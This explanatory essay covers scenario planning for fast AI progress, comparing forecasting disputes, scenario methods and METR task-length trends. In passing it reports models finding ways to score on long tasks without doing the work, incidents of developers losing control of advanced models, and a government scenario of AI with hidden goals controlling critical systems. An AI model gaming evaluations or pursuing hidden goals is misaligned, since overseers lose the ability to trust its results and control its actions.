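# Scenario planning for rapid technological transitions, and why planners prefer challenges that can be met

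## What scenario planning is and why fast change makes it harder

Scenario planning is a way to prepare for a future that nobody can forecast well. Planners write several accounts of how events could unfold, then check how well their plan would work in each. Armies, oil companies and governments have used the method. It is hardest to use in a rapid transition, meaning a technological change whose main effects arrive faster than institutions usually respond. Artificial intelligence is the main current example, and an earlier one is molecular nanotechnology, the proposed manufacture of goods molecule by molecule.

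People often confuse forecasts, scenarios, stress tests and plans. A forecast states what will happen or how likely it is, such as a 30 per cent chance of rain on the Saturday of a village fair. A scenario is an internally consistent account of how events could unfold, which planners use to test plans and do not offer as a prediction. One of the fair's organisers might suppose that rain starts at eleven, when the stalls are already up. Four hundred people make for a hall that holds a hundred and fifty, and the cars at the bottom of the field sink into the mud and block the gate, so the ambulance on duty cannot leave. A stress test is narrower. The organisers consider increasing loads on one part of their arrangements until it fails, for instance by asking the marquee firm how much wind the poles can withstand. The plan is what they decide to do, which here means parking the cars on the road,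 booking the school gym as well, and agreeing who may call off the fair.

If the chance of rain had been 10 per cent, the organisers might have decided not to pay for the gym. But the blocked gate would have been just as bad a flaw, and no estimate of the chance of rain would have led them to notice it.

Planners write scenarios of what is likely, what is possible and what is wanted. A scenario of what is likely extends present trends and is close to a forecast, like the baseline a finance ministry uses for next year's tax receipts. A scenario of what is possible describes events that would matter if they happened, even if they are improbable. The wet fair is an example, and most preparedness work uses scenarios of this kind. For a scenario of what is wanted, planners start from a goal and work backwards, as when a city council describes its streets without petrol cars in 2040 and asks what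 it would have to build by 2030. People can be misled when they take a vivid account of a possible future for a prediction, or when a minister presents the hoped-for future as the likely one.

The method began in war planning. In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that worked for the military, wrote accounts of the future as if they were written by people living in it. He called them scenarios, and became notorious for using them to suggest that a country could win a nuclear war. In France, in the same years, Gaston Berger developed *la prospective*, which used descriptions of a desirable future to guide public policy. The version best known in business comes from Pierre Wack, who started scenario work at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell in 1971, two years before the oil shock. Many companies then planned around a single "official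 future", often a trend line from the accounts department. Shell made planning for several possible futures famous, though how much the scenarios helped Shell is still disputed.

### Deep uncertainty and the date of human-level AI

The organisers of the fair can rely on their 30 per cent because forecasters have checked their methods against many past days. Planners often have no such record. Deep uncertainty means that experts cannot agree on the probabilities, or on the model that would produce them. The debate over when AI will match human abilities is a good example.

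Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed that argument for RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it. They mainly use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean systems that can perform most economically valuable work at least as well as people, across a wide range of fields. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance of something similar by 2047. A year earlier, the median date was 2060. On Metaculus, which pools many forecasters' predictions, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Some heads of leading AI companies expected AGI within one to four years.

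Wording accounts for a surprisingly large part of this spread. AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, asked about "high-level machine intelligence", AI that can do every task without help, better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asked about "full automation of labor", the point at which, for every occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than people. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close, but the medians were 2047 and 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute some of the gap to the time it takes to deploy a technology across an economy. But the question was whether anyone *could* build the machines, so much of the 69-year gap looks like an effect of phrasing. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, includes another oddity from the same survey.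 The median researcher gave a 25 per cent chance of machines that can do everything by the early 2030s, but only a 5 per cent chance of a machine that can do an AI researcher's job by 2033.

Some disputes about dates go away once forecasters state what they are dating. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when it is widely used in products and workplaces, and when it has measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right.

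Even so, people with similar training, in the same organisations, looking at the same data, reach very different conclusions. They differ over whether present methods will suffice if developers add more computing power and data, how quickly an economy can absorb the result, and how fast AI will improve once it can do AI research. More evidence of the usual sort may not resolve these differences. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compared respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The two groups forecast the year's progress about equally well; those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two people can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree completely about how those scores relate to replacing a human worker.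 Another year of scores will not settle that disagreement, because it is over the model used to interpret them.

Later forecasts in 2026 have not narrowed the range. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers that a panel of experts gave in April and May. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The 2050 date is not evidence of a retreat from 2047, because the bar was different. The system had to be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the desk tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

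In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. They belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the detailed scenario *AI 2027*. The biggest influence on their forecast was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI itself. Less than three months earlier, the chance of an acceleration as large as the one they now infer was under 4 per cent in the most aggressive version of their own model. As recently as late 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group, had moved his date for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030.

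The recent record favours the faster forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against eighteen months of results and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, were among the least accurate, while company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. But skill over eighteen months may not carry over to a one-off event that has never happened, and a model whose forecast was badly wrong in November can be wrong again, in either direction. A planner therefore has good reason to take 2027 seriously, but not to build the whole plan around it.

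Sarma and colleagues take a similar view. They rate the general movement towards earlier dates as a robust signal and any specific date as a weak one, and they advise planners to use forecasts as material for scenarios instead of as dates to optimise around. They point out that defence planners work out responses to a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They add that a probability alone is of limited use to an official who has to act, because hearing that an event has a 20 per cent chance does not tell the official whether a given policy would change that figure. Forecasters can help by asking conditional questions. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel judged many of the risks under specified scenarios of AI progress, which allowed the institute to estimate part of the extra danger from rapid progress.

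### What speed changes

Uncertainty about timing would matter less if planners could watch events and adjust. For example, a national preparedness office might have to plan for AI that can do most remote office work. If the change took thirty years, the office could track employment figures and respond as they moved, but if it took two years, the office would have much less data to guide its response.

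Fast change would give a planning office less warning. In the spring survey, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80 per cent success, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. METR had already measured a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Official assessments also struggle to keep up. The *International AI Safety Report*, an annual review of the evidence, came out in January 2025 and needed two updates before the end of that year. Sarma and colleagues also raise the possibility that the sharpest gains will come inside AI companies, before any product reaches the public. In that case, an office that relies on labour statistics would be tracking the wrong data.

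A government would also have less time to learn from its mistakes. Governments usually get a new programme partly wrong and then repair it. Sarma and colleagues note that better unemployment insurance and retraining schemes take years of legislative and administrative work, so if office jobs disappeared within eighteen months, the first attempt would probably be the only one. Security officials already have some experience of this problem. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey of national security practitioners by the Institute for Security and Technology, lead author Mariami Tkeshelashvili remarks that many respondents had revised their predictions in the past few months. Several incidents in which developers lost control of advanced models happened after the survey closed. Some people in the industry would rather change the speed itself. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from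 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asks the United States government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, arguing that society may need the option to gain time.

Crises would overlap partly because of arithmetic. Over a long period, the average number of crises an institution faces at once equals the number that begin each year multiplied by the years each takes to resolve. If each takes two years and one begins every five years, the average is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, and most of the time the institution has nothing urgent to do. If one begins every six months, the average is 2 × 2 = 4. These numbers are invented, but the relation holds for any numbers that stay steady for long enough. It leaves out the worst problem, which is that crises compete for the same money and staff. Mass redundancies raise the cost of benefits just as income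 tax receipts fall, and the officials needed to redesign the benefit system may already be fighting automated fraud against it.

Finally, past cases become less reliable guides. American factories began adopting electricity two to four decades before it raised productivity across the sector. If AI follows the same pattern, the preparedness office has plenty of time. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and a capable enough AI system might help with its own installation, which electric motors could not do. Those who expect slow change reply that sign-ups are a poor measure: a firm can give everyone a chatbot in a week and still need years to reorganise its work, settle who is liable for errors and overcome opposition from staff. This is a fair point, though it may well hold for hospitals and courts but not for call centres. The office therefore can't assume that AI will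 take as long as electricity did, though it remains possible.

A planning office needs scenarios, but it can invent far more than it has the staff to prepare for. Three terms help to sort them. A bounded scenario is one whose harm has stated limits of size, place or time, so that planners can specify a response. A manageable scenario is one in which some action open to the planner makes the outcome substantially better. A hopeless scenario is one in which the outcome is equally bad whatever the planner does. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to concentrate on scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging, but an office could find many that meet all three conditions and still not know which are worth preparing for first.

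## Building a set of scenarios

Before writing any scenarios, the team settles what decision has to be made, who will make it, and how far ahead to look. Knowing the decision gives planners a reason to leave out most of the futures they could imagine.

Suppose the national preparedness office advises a finance minister who will choose next spring among three preparations for AI that can do most remote office work: a faster system for paying unemployment benefit, a reserve fund, and a retraining scheme. The office sets the horizon for its scenarios at the end of 2031. The new payment system would take three years to build, so scenarios that stopped in 2028 could not show whether it was worth having. If they ran to 2050, the minister could reasonably put off the decision.

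*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) follows the management scholar Paul Schoemaker in having the planner write two lists. Concerns are what the organisation cares about, which for the office are the number of people claiming benefit and the tax coming in. Drivers are the uncertain factors whose outcomes distinguish one scenario from another, such as how fast employers replace staff. A story that changes none of the concerns is of no use, however striking. For example, AI winning literary prizes would give the office nothing to do unless claims or tax receipts changed.

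The minister's own choices belong on neither list. If a scenario already contains a generous retraining scheme, nobody can use it to judge whether to pay for one. For the same reason, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science, leaves out any new action by the UK government.

### Two uncertainties, four worlds

The simplest method grew out of Shell's work. Planners pick the two drivers that matter most and are hardest to predict, choose two outcomes for each, combine these into four worlds, and write a story for each world. The method is called intuitive logics because planners rely on their own judgement of what would lead to what, with little or no calculation.

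The office might first build four scenarios by combining two levels of AI's ability to do office work (partial or nearly complete) with two levels of employers' use of it (low or high). Both are uncertain, but they tend to move together. Suppose AI has an even chance of being able to do nearly all office work by 2031, and that use is 90 per cent likely to be high if it can and 10 per cent likely if it cannot. The two scenarios in which ability and use match then have a 45 per cent chance each, and the other two have 5 per cent each. An unlikely scenario may still be worth developing, but the office should know that it is unlikely before dividing its time equally among the four.

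It would do better to cross the speed at which employers replace staff with the country's ability to tax the resulting profits. These two are closer to independent, because foreign companies may own the AI whether the change is fast or slow. If replacement is fast and the profits are taxable, the minister has many more claimants and the money to support them, and the difficulty is paying them quickly enough. If replacement is fast and the profits go abroad, claims rise while receipts fall, and the reserve fund matters more than the payment system. If replacement is slow and the profits go abroad, tax receipts fall gradually and there are few extra claimants. If replacement is slow and the profits are taxable, the office has little to do.

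Another advantage of using four worlds is that none of them is in the middle. If the office had written slow, medium and fast scenarios, many readers would have taken the medium one as the forecast and planned only for that. Sarma and colleagues warn against anchoring plans on "comfortable, seemingly probable futures". They add that preparations for harder cases often work well in easier ones.

A minister can remember four scenarios, and a dozen people can sketch them in a day. The drawback is that factors other than the two drivers get little attention. The office's grid, for example, leaves out an attack on the benefit system and a court ruling that makes employers liable for an AI's mistakes. Because a small group chooses the drivers, the scenarios also reflect that group's habits of mind. Abdelwahed and colleagues mention tunnel vision, which draws people to the futures that feel most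 familiar, and say the evidence is mixed on whether scenario workshops correct it.

### Every combination of yes-or-no questions

A planner can reduce favouritism by declaring the questions in advance and accepting every combination of answers. For example, the office might ask three yes-or-no questions: Will employers have replaced at least a fifth of remote office jobs by the end of 2031? Will the country be able to tax most of the profits? Will most people who lose office jobs find new work within a year? Two answers to each question give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 scenarios, so anyone can check that none is missing.

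Each further question doubles the number of possible scenarios, so ten questions give 1,024, and planners have to sample. Choosing combinations deliberately covers more with fewer scenarios than drawing them at random. For the office's three questions, four scenarios are enough to show every possible pair of answers to any two questions. One scenario answers yes to all three, and each of the other three answers yes to a different single question. Even with ten questions, six well-chosen scenarios can show every pair.

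The office's four scenarios can't show every combination of three outcomes, though. They leave out fast replacement with taxable profits and no new work, where the country has a great many claimants and can afford to pay them. A faster payment system would probably do the most good in that world, so the office adds that combination by hand as a fifth scenario.

The method's weakness is that it depends on which questions planners ask and where they set the thresholds. If the threshold is a fifth of jobs, a loss of 21 per cent is grouped with a loss of 90 per cent and separated from a loss of 19 per cent. And if nobody asked whether the payment system might be down for a month, none of the eight combinations will include that possibility, however complete the set looks.

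### Many factors with many values

Morphological analysis allows more detail. Planners list the factors and give each a handful of possible values. Each combination of one value per factor is a candidate scenario, and planners remove those whose values contradict each other. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of factors. Ten factors with five values each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations, which would take 113 days to review nonstop at one per second.

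Planners can judge pairs of values instead of whole futures. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair of factors has 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of values, so the planners have 1,125 judgements to make, which is tedious but possible. Each pair of values they rule out eliminates 390,625 combinations, or 4 per cent of the total, and a computer can remove them.

This efficiency is also a danger, because a hasty judgement can rule out a future that will happen. If the office decides that high unemployment among clerks cannot go with rising wages for clerks, it discards 4 per cent of its possible futures, perhaps wrongly, since employers might dismiss the juniors and pay more for the few experts they keep. Checking pairs also misses some contradictions. A government can combine any two of higher spending, lower taxes and no extra borrowing, but it can't easily combine all three. Even after the contradictory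 combinations are removed, there are usually far too many left to write up, so people have to choose among them. If the planners already have a plan to test, they can instead use a computer model to search for the conditions in which it fails, a method called scenario discovery.

### The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios

A think tank, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), combined yes-or-no questions with morphological analysis between August 2024 and April 2025. The team began with 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI. It kept nine, chosen to be as independent of one another as possible in cause and effect, and gave each a threshold. Two concern what AI can do: whether agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) reliably manage routine office tasks of more than five steps, and whether AI makes AI research at least three times as fast. Two concern safety: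 whether safeguards prevent large-scale misuse, and whether developers know how to keep AI aligned with their goals once people can no longer check its work. The other five concern who has the technology and how states behave:

- whether the American lead over China is less than a year;
- whether one developer is at least a year ahead of all others;
- whether anyone can download the weights of a very large model, meaning the numbers that make it work;
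- whether the American and Chinese governments are in an open race;
- whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have agreed to restrict the most advanced AI.

Nine yes-or-no factors give 512 combinations. CFG checked pairs and triplets of factors and removed combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, one rule excludes an arms race without automated AI research, because CFG thinks governments would not treat AI as a national security priority without such automation. Applying the four exclusions that CFG describes leaves 210 combinations. The team then used its judgement to group the remaining combinations into about ten storylines, based on whether the differences between them would change a policymaker's decision. Twenty outside experts, none with direct ties to industry, commented on the drafts.

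CFG published its rules, so others can check them, and two contain mistakes. CFG's list of factors defines a narrow American lead as less than a year, but its explanation of one rule defines it as at least a year. Another rule, as coded, excludes the cases CFG meant to keep. This may have done little harm, since people, not a program, chose the final set, but anyone who ran the rules through a computer would get a different set.

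The result, CFG's *The future of AI*, has five scenarios with two endings each, written as year-by-year narratives. They differ mainly in how fast AI advances and how few organisations control it. In Plateau, making models bigger stops improving them much, and AI settles into useful but narrow products. One ending is a calm "bright winter", in which AI is cheap and ordinary. In the other, a late breakthrough spreads through freely available models, hackers remove the safeguards, and ransomware overwhelms shops and town halls. In Big AI, a few companies control capable agents, which leads either to an economy full of digital workers or to firms too powerful for governments to challenge. In Diplomacy, a serious AI incident slows the largest training runs. AI then either advances under licences and careful controls, or the pause proves unstable and competition returns. Arms Race ends in war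 over Taiwan or in a long standoff. CFG added the standoff after reviewers questioned its assumption that rivalry must lead to open conflict. In Take-off, AI research speeds up its own progress.

The set also reflects what CFG worried about. CFG left out scenarios in which very powerful downloadable models exist without large-scale misuse, saying this was "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse mattered more for policy. It also wanted to keep the number of scenarios down. If a minister tested a ban on such models against this set, the ban would look better than it should, because the set leaves out worlds in which they do no great harm. Smaller and older downloadable models do spread without disaster in the bright winter scenario. In *Scenarios in Computing Research*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) quote the scholar Cynthia Selin's remark that "in the end scenarios are always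 selective and political". Selection is unavoidable, but readers can correct for it here because CFG stated its reason.

The preparedness office would have a different complaint, which is that CFG dropped job loss as one of its 16 discarded factors. CFG regarded job loss as a consequence of other factors, not a driver. That makes sense for a study of AI governance as a whole, but an office that pays unemployment benefit needs scenarios that vary job loss above all.

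### The British government's scenarios

Work is central to the British set of AI scenarios, which GO-Science began developing in 2023 with contributions from more than 70 experts. The team started with five uncertainties about AI, each with two extreme outcomes for 2030, which gave 32 combinations. They checked whether each outcome was compatible with every other and removed the combinations that made no sense, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. GO-Science published the five scenarios in April 2025 and replaced them in June 2026, after AI had become much more capable and far more widely used.

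For the new version, GO-Science kept most of the framework but split one uncertainty, which had covered both how widely people use AI and what happens to jobs. The team made this change in response to reviewers' comments, because a country can use AI everywhere and still employ most of its clerks. That left six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5, with the ends of each scale marking the plausible range for 2030. A 1 for capability, for instance, still means AI much more capable than that of mid-2026. The scores for four of the five scenarios are as follows.

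| Uncertainty | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Distribution and model access | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Security | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Adoption | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Labour displacement | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028, the AI market falls, and job losses stay mostly among junior staff doing routine work. In Open Frontier, AI is no more capable than in Slow Burn, but cheap downloadable models spread widely. Firms in technology, finance and professional services lay off many people, and attackers generally stay ahead of defenders. In Take-Off, the fifth scenario, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. The United States controls access, China is close behind, and both neglect safety. Some AI systems have acquired hidden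 goals in training and now control critical systems.

Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy matter most to the preparedness office because AI can do most of a remote worker's job in both. In Augmented Growth, laws, habits and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, firms use AI to produce more, and overall unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, firms rapidly automate many remote jobs from 2029, and only half of the displaced workers find new jobs. Much of the profit goes abroad, so income tax revenue falls while welfare costs rise. The two scenarios have the same capability score, so the office could not use a forecast of AI's abilities, however accurate, to determine which one to expect. The pair also keeps readers from settling on a comfortable middle, because anyone who picks the middle level of capability still has to choose between stable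 employment and recession-level unemployment.

The table also shows adoption rising with capability. Adoption is 1 and 3 in the scenarios with less capable AI, and 4 and 5 in those with more capable AI. GO-Science says it generally assumed that greater capability would lead to greater use, but that the opposite could happen if law, cost or distrust kept AI out of workplaces. The office should therefore write its own scenario in which AI could do most office work by 2031 but few employers let it. In that scenario, ministers might conclude from steady employment figures that the danger had passed, even though a single change in liability law could trigger several years of job cuts at once.

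Like CFG, GO-Science gives no probabilities. It hopes departments will use the scenarios as a shared baseline. Doing so saves work and lets departments compare plans, but if the scenarios omit a possible future, every department may overlook it. GO-Science also encourages departments to develop versions for their own fields.

### Cross-impact analysis

The methods so far rely on judgement to decide whether two outcomes go together. Cross-impact analysis puts numbers on the connection. According to the Millennium Project's *Cross-Impact Method*, Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed it in 1966 after asking whether forecasters could use people's views about how future events affect one another.

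Planners begin by listing events. Experts estimate the chance of each event by itself, then its chance if each of the others happens in turn. For ten events, this means 10 single estimates and 90 conditional ones. In a process called Monte Carlo simulation, a computer then plays the events out thousands of times, choosing at random which ones occur and adjusting the chances of the rest, and counts the combinations that result. Planners can change one estimate and rerun the simulation to see which events have the most influence.

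Suppose the office's experts give a 50 per cent chance of AI that can do most office work by 2031, and a 30 per cent chance of unemployment above 10 per cent among office workers. If the AI arrives, they put the chance of that unemployment at 50 per cent. The chance of both is then 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 per cent. That leaves 5 per cent for high unemployment without the AI, so the chance of high unemployment if the AI doesn't arrive is 0.05 ÷ 0.5, or 10 per cent. But if the experts had put the chance of high unemployment given the AI at 70 per cent, the chance of both would be 35 per cent, which is more than the 30 per cent they gave for high unemployment from any cause. At least one of the estimates would have to change. People easily make this mistake when they answer a hundred such questions. Jackson and Lawton (1976), in *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis*, set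 out the conditions that a set of estimates must meet, and already had misgivings about how practitioners were applying the method.

This is useful because experts have to say how one event would change another, which is mostly what makes the exercise interesting. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) describes one application, in which a group led by Kyle Kilian found four clusters of AI futures, ranging from slow progress in a world of closed, protectionist states to fast, centralised progress that began outside the West.

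A full exercise can take months, and *Risk assessment at AGI companies* reports no empirical study of whether the results are accurate. The simulation ranks the most likely combinations first, so planners can overlook the rare disasters they most need to see. *Cross-impact analysis experimentation using two techniques to revise marginal probabilities* (2011) found that the ranking of events by importance could depend on which of two methods the analyst used to adjust the estimates. A more basic objection under deep uncertainty is that experts who cannot agree on the probability of one event are unlikely to agree on ninety conditional probabilities.

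A later version, cross-impact balance, replaces probabilities with expert scores, from −3 to +3, for how strongly each outcome hinders or supports every other. A scenario is consistent if each factor is in the state that the other factors support most. Suppose very able AI scores +3 for fast replacement of staff and −3 for slow, while strict liability for employers scores −2 for fast and +2 for slow. Fast replacement then totals +1 and slow −1, so a scenario with able AI, strict liability and slow replacement is inconsistent. If the experts had scored the effect of able AI at 1 instead of 3, fast would total −1 and slow +1, and the same scenario would be consistent. This scenario, which is missing from the British set, could therefore enter or leave the office's set because of one score that nobody knows well.

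### Widening a set by computer

Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, dealt with that weakness by varying the scores at random, more widely where confidence was low, and recording how often a scenario stayed consistent. They also replaced the human experts with one language model, which played five specialists in a study of Germany's energy transition. The specialists agreed on 15 factors with three states each, which gives more than 14 million combinations. A human workshop would struggle to settle the 1,890 scores this requires. The model produced over 250,000 words of discussion, which anyone can inspect. Ross and Ross acknowledge that their method looks for states in which a system settles and does not explicitly model abrupt breaks, which is a serious limit for a rapid transition.

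They had good reason to tell the simulated specialists to argue and not to agree too quickly. *Prompting for Policy* (2025) compared panels of simulated economic forecasters with a real panel. The simulated forecasters gave very similar answers even though the prompts described many different people, while the human experts varied. The descriptions turned out to be unnecessary. Those were numerical forecasts by earlier models, so newer models writing stories may do better, but agreement among five specialists simulated by one model is still weak evidence that five real experts would agree.

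It is easier to generate many scenarios than to generate surprising ones. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) generated 8,356 scenarios of AI agents going wrong at work and asked 45 workers to rate a sample from their own occupations. On a five-point scale, the workers rated the scenarios 4.03 for plausibility but only 2.96 for originality. A preparedness office could use such a list to check that it had forgotten nothing obvious, but it would be unwise to expect the list to contain something nobody had thought of.

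Abdelwahed and colleagues generate scenarios with Polyscene, a program that uses automated planning, a branch of AI concerned with finding sequences of actions. They avoid language models because, they argue, the stories these produce read smoothly but often contradict themselves. An analyst describes the present situation, the events that could happen, what each event requires and changes, and what each actor wants. The program finds every outcome that some chain of events can reach within a fixed length and returns one story for each. It rejects chains in which an actor does something pointless or an event connects to nothing else, and it drops the outcome that the organisation already expects. It does not rank stories by likelihood, which would favour familiar futures.

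The program was tested on relations among China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States as of 1 January 2021. These six countries form 15 pairs, and each pair can be at war or at peace, which gives 32,768 combinations. With chains of up to five events, the program reached eight of these combinations. Five pairs went to war in at least one of the eight, and by the start of 2026 three of those five had fought: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. None of the ten pairs that stayed at peace in all eight had fought.

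The starting data already rated seven pairs as tense or hostile, and those seven included all three wars, so a plain list of bad relationships would have included them too. This makes the result less impressive than the odds suggest, although five pairs picked at random would include all three wars only about 2 per cent of the time. Abdelwahed and colleagues also chose the countries after the wars had happened, and they offer the comparison as an illustration rather than a separate test.

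The stories were less accurate than the endings. In the one that leads to war between Russia and Ukraine, Ukraine asks Iran for help against Russia. A second trial, on shipping routes, included the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea that began in December 2023, but attributed it to a blocked canal instead of attacks on ships. It missed the European car factories that stopped work the following month, because that outcome needed a chain of more than five events. It also missed the cargo that crossed Panama by rail during a drought, because the model had no railway. Longer chains can't add something the analyst left out of the model, but they do help with some gaps. With seven events, the conflict set grew from eight outcomes to eleven, including the Russian and American wars at the same time, as happened in June 2025.

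The preparedness office can borrow the idea without the software by writing, for each scenario, the chain of events that would lead there from today. The chain is easy to write for fast replacement with profits abroad and no new work. A foreign company sells an AI clerk for less than a salary, one bank cuts its back office, its competitors follow, the supplier books the profits overseas, and receipts fall just as claims rise. Slow replacement with taxable profits and lasting unemployment is harder to explain, because if employers are replacing few people, those few should be able to find work. The office can complete that chain only by adding an ordinary recession, which none of its three questions covers, so it adds the state of the economy to its list of drivers.

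## Putting the speed of change into a scenario

The preparedness office now has a chain of events for each scenario, but the chains have no dates. If claims from laid-off office workers rise over six years, the minister has a very different problem than if they rise by the same amount in one year. The office needs dates to find out which preparations would be ready in time.

### The lead-time test

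Lead time is the time between starting a preparation and being able to use it. When the office waits for a warning sign before starting, the preparation will be ready in time only if its lead time is no longer than the gap between the sign and the crisis.

Suppose the sign is a large bank replacing most of its back office with AI. The crisis comes nine months later, when people file more benefit claims than the present system can process. An exercise to rehearse the response takes three months to arrange, so planners can wait for the sign and still have six months to spare. A law to tax the AI suppliers' profits takes eighteen months, so work on it must start nine months before the sign. A new payment system takes three years, so work on that must start 27 months before the sign.

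The minister therefore has to decide on the law and the payment system without a sign, because waiting for one would mean facing the crisis with neither in place. Starting early may waste work, since the crisis may never come, but the office can limit the waste by starting with the work that uses the fewest resources. If the law needs twelve months of drafting and six in parliament, the drafting still has to start nine months before the sign, but the minister need not ask parliament for anything until three months after it. If the sign never appears, the government has lost some lawyers' time.

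The office can start preparing only once it notices the sign. If it relies on official figures that come out two months late, the nine months shrink to seven, and a preparation that takes eight months finishes a month late. An earlier sign would give more time but cause more false alarms. Two years before the crisis, for example, a company might launch an AI clerk that costs less than a salary. That would leave enough time to pass the law, but many such products will fail. If the office treated every launch as a trigger (a sign level at which an agreed action starts), it would begin work on many laws it never needed.

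Averages can also mislead planners. If the gap between a warning sign and the change it signals is equally likely to be three months or fifteen, the average is nine months, but a nine-month preparation that starts when the sign appears would be late half the time.

### How a growth rate sets the calendar

Those nine months were invented, but forecasters of AI often get their dates by extending a trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the usual measure. METR estimates how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that METR predicts it will complete half the time. The agent usually finishes much faster than a person would.

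Suppose the office uses 8-hour tasks as its sign, and assumes that employers can replace staff on a large scale once task length reaches 167 hours, about a month's work. Task length then has to grow 20.9 times (167 ÷ 8), which takes about 4.4 doublings (log₂ 20.9). That is about 17.5 months if task length doubles every four months, and about 31 months if it doubles every seven.

The seven-month figure comes from METR's first data, which METR (2026) describes as a smooth trend from 2019 to 2025. Progress has since been faster. As of October 2026, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's fit for the period after 2023 as 129 days per doubling (95 per cent confidence interval: 104 to 158 days). The table shows what each rate would mean for the eighteen-month law if the office started it when AI reached 8-hour tasks.

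| Time per doubling | Months from 8-hour to 167-hour tasks | The eighteen-month law |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 31 | 13 months early |
| 158 days | 23 | 5 months early |
| 129 days | 18.6 | about 2 weeks early |
| 4 months | 17.5 | about 2 weeks late |
| 104 days | 15 | 3 months late |

Within METR's margin of error, the law could be either on time or late. Small changes in the assumed rate also change professional forecasts. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo cut his assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. This was one of several reasons Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace an AI company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

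The starting point matters as much as the rate. Metavert puts leading models at 16 hours or more with a 50 per cent success rate, but at only 3 to 4 hours with an 80 per cent success rate. At 129 days per doubling, going from 16 hours to 167 takes about 14 months, while going from 3 or 4 hours to 167 takes about two years. An employer responsible for payroll mistakes would presumably want the 80 per cent standard or a stricter one.

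Measurements of long tasks are also the least reliable. METR's January 2026 set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and used estimates for the rest. According to Metavert, reviewers judged at least 16 per cent of the apparent successes on tasks of more than eight hours illegitimate, because the models had found ways to score without doing the work. METR warned in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models did worse where the work called for judgement. When asked to design new tests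 of AI, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

Some doublings of the AI time horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A rate measured while models were improving over the easier range may overestimate later progress.

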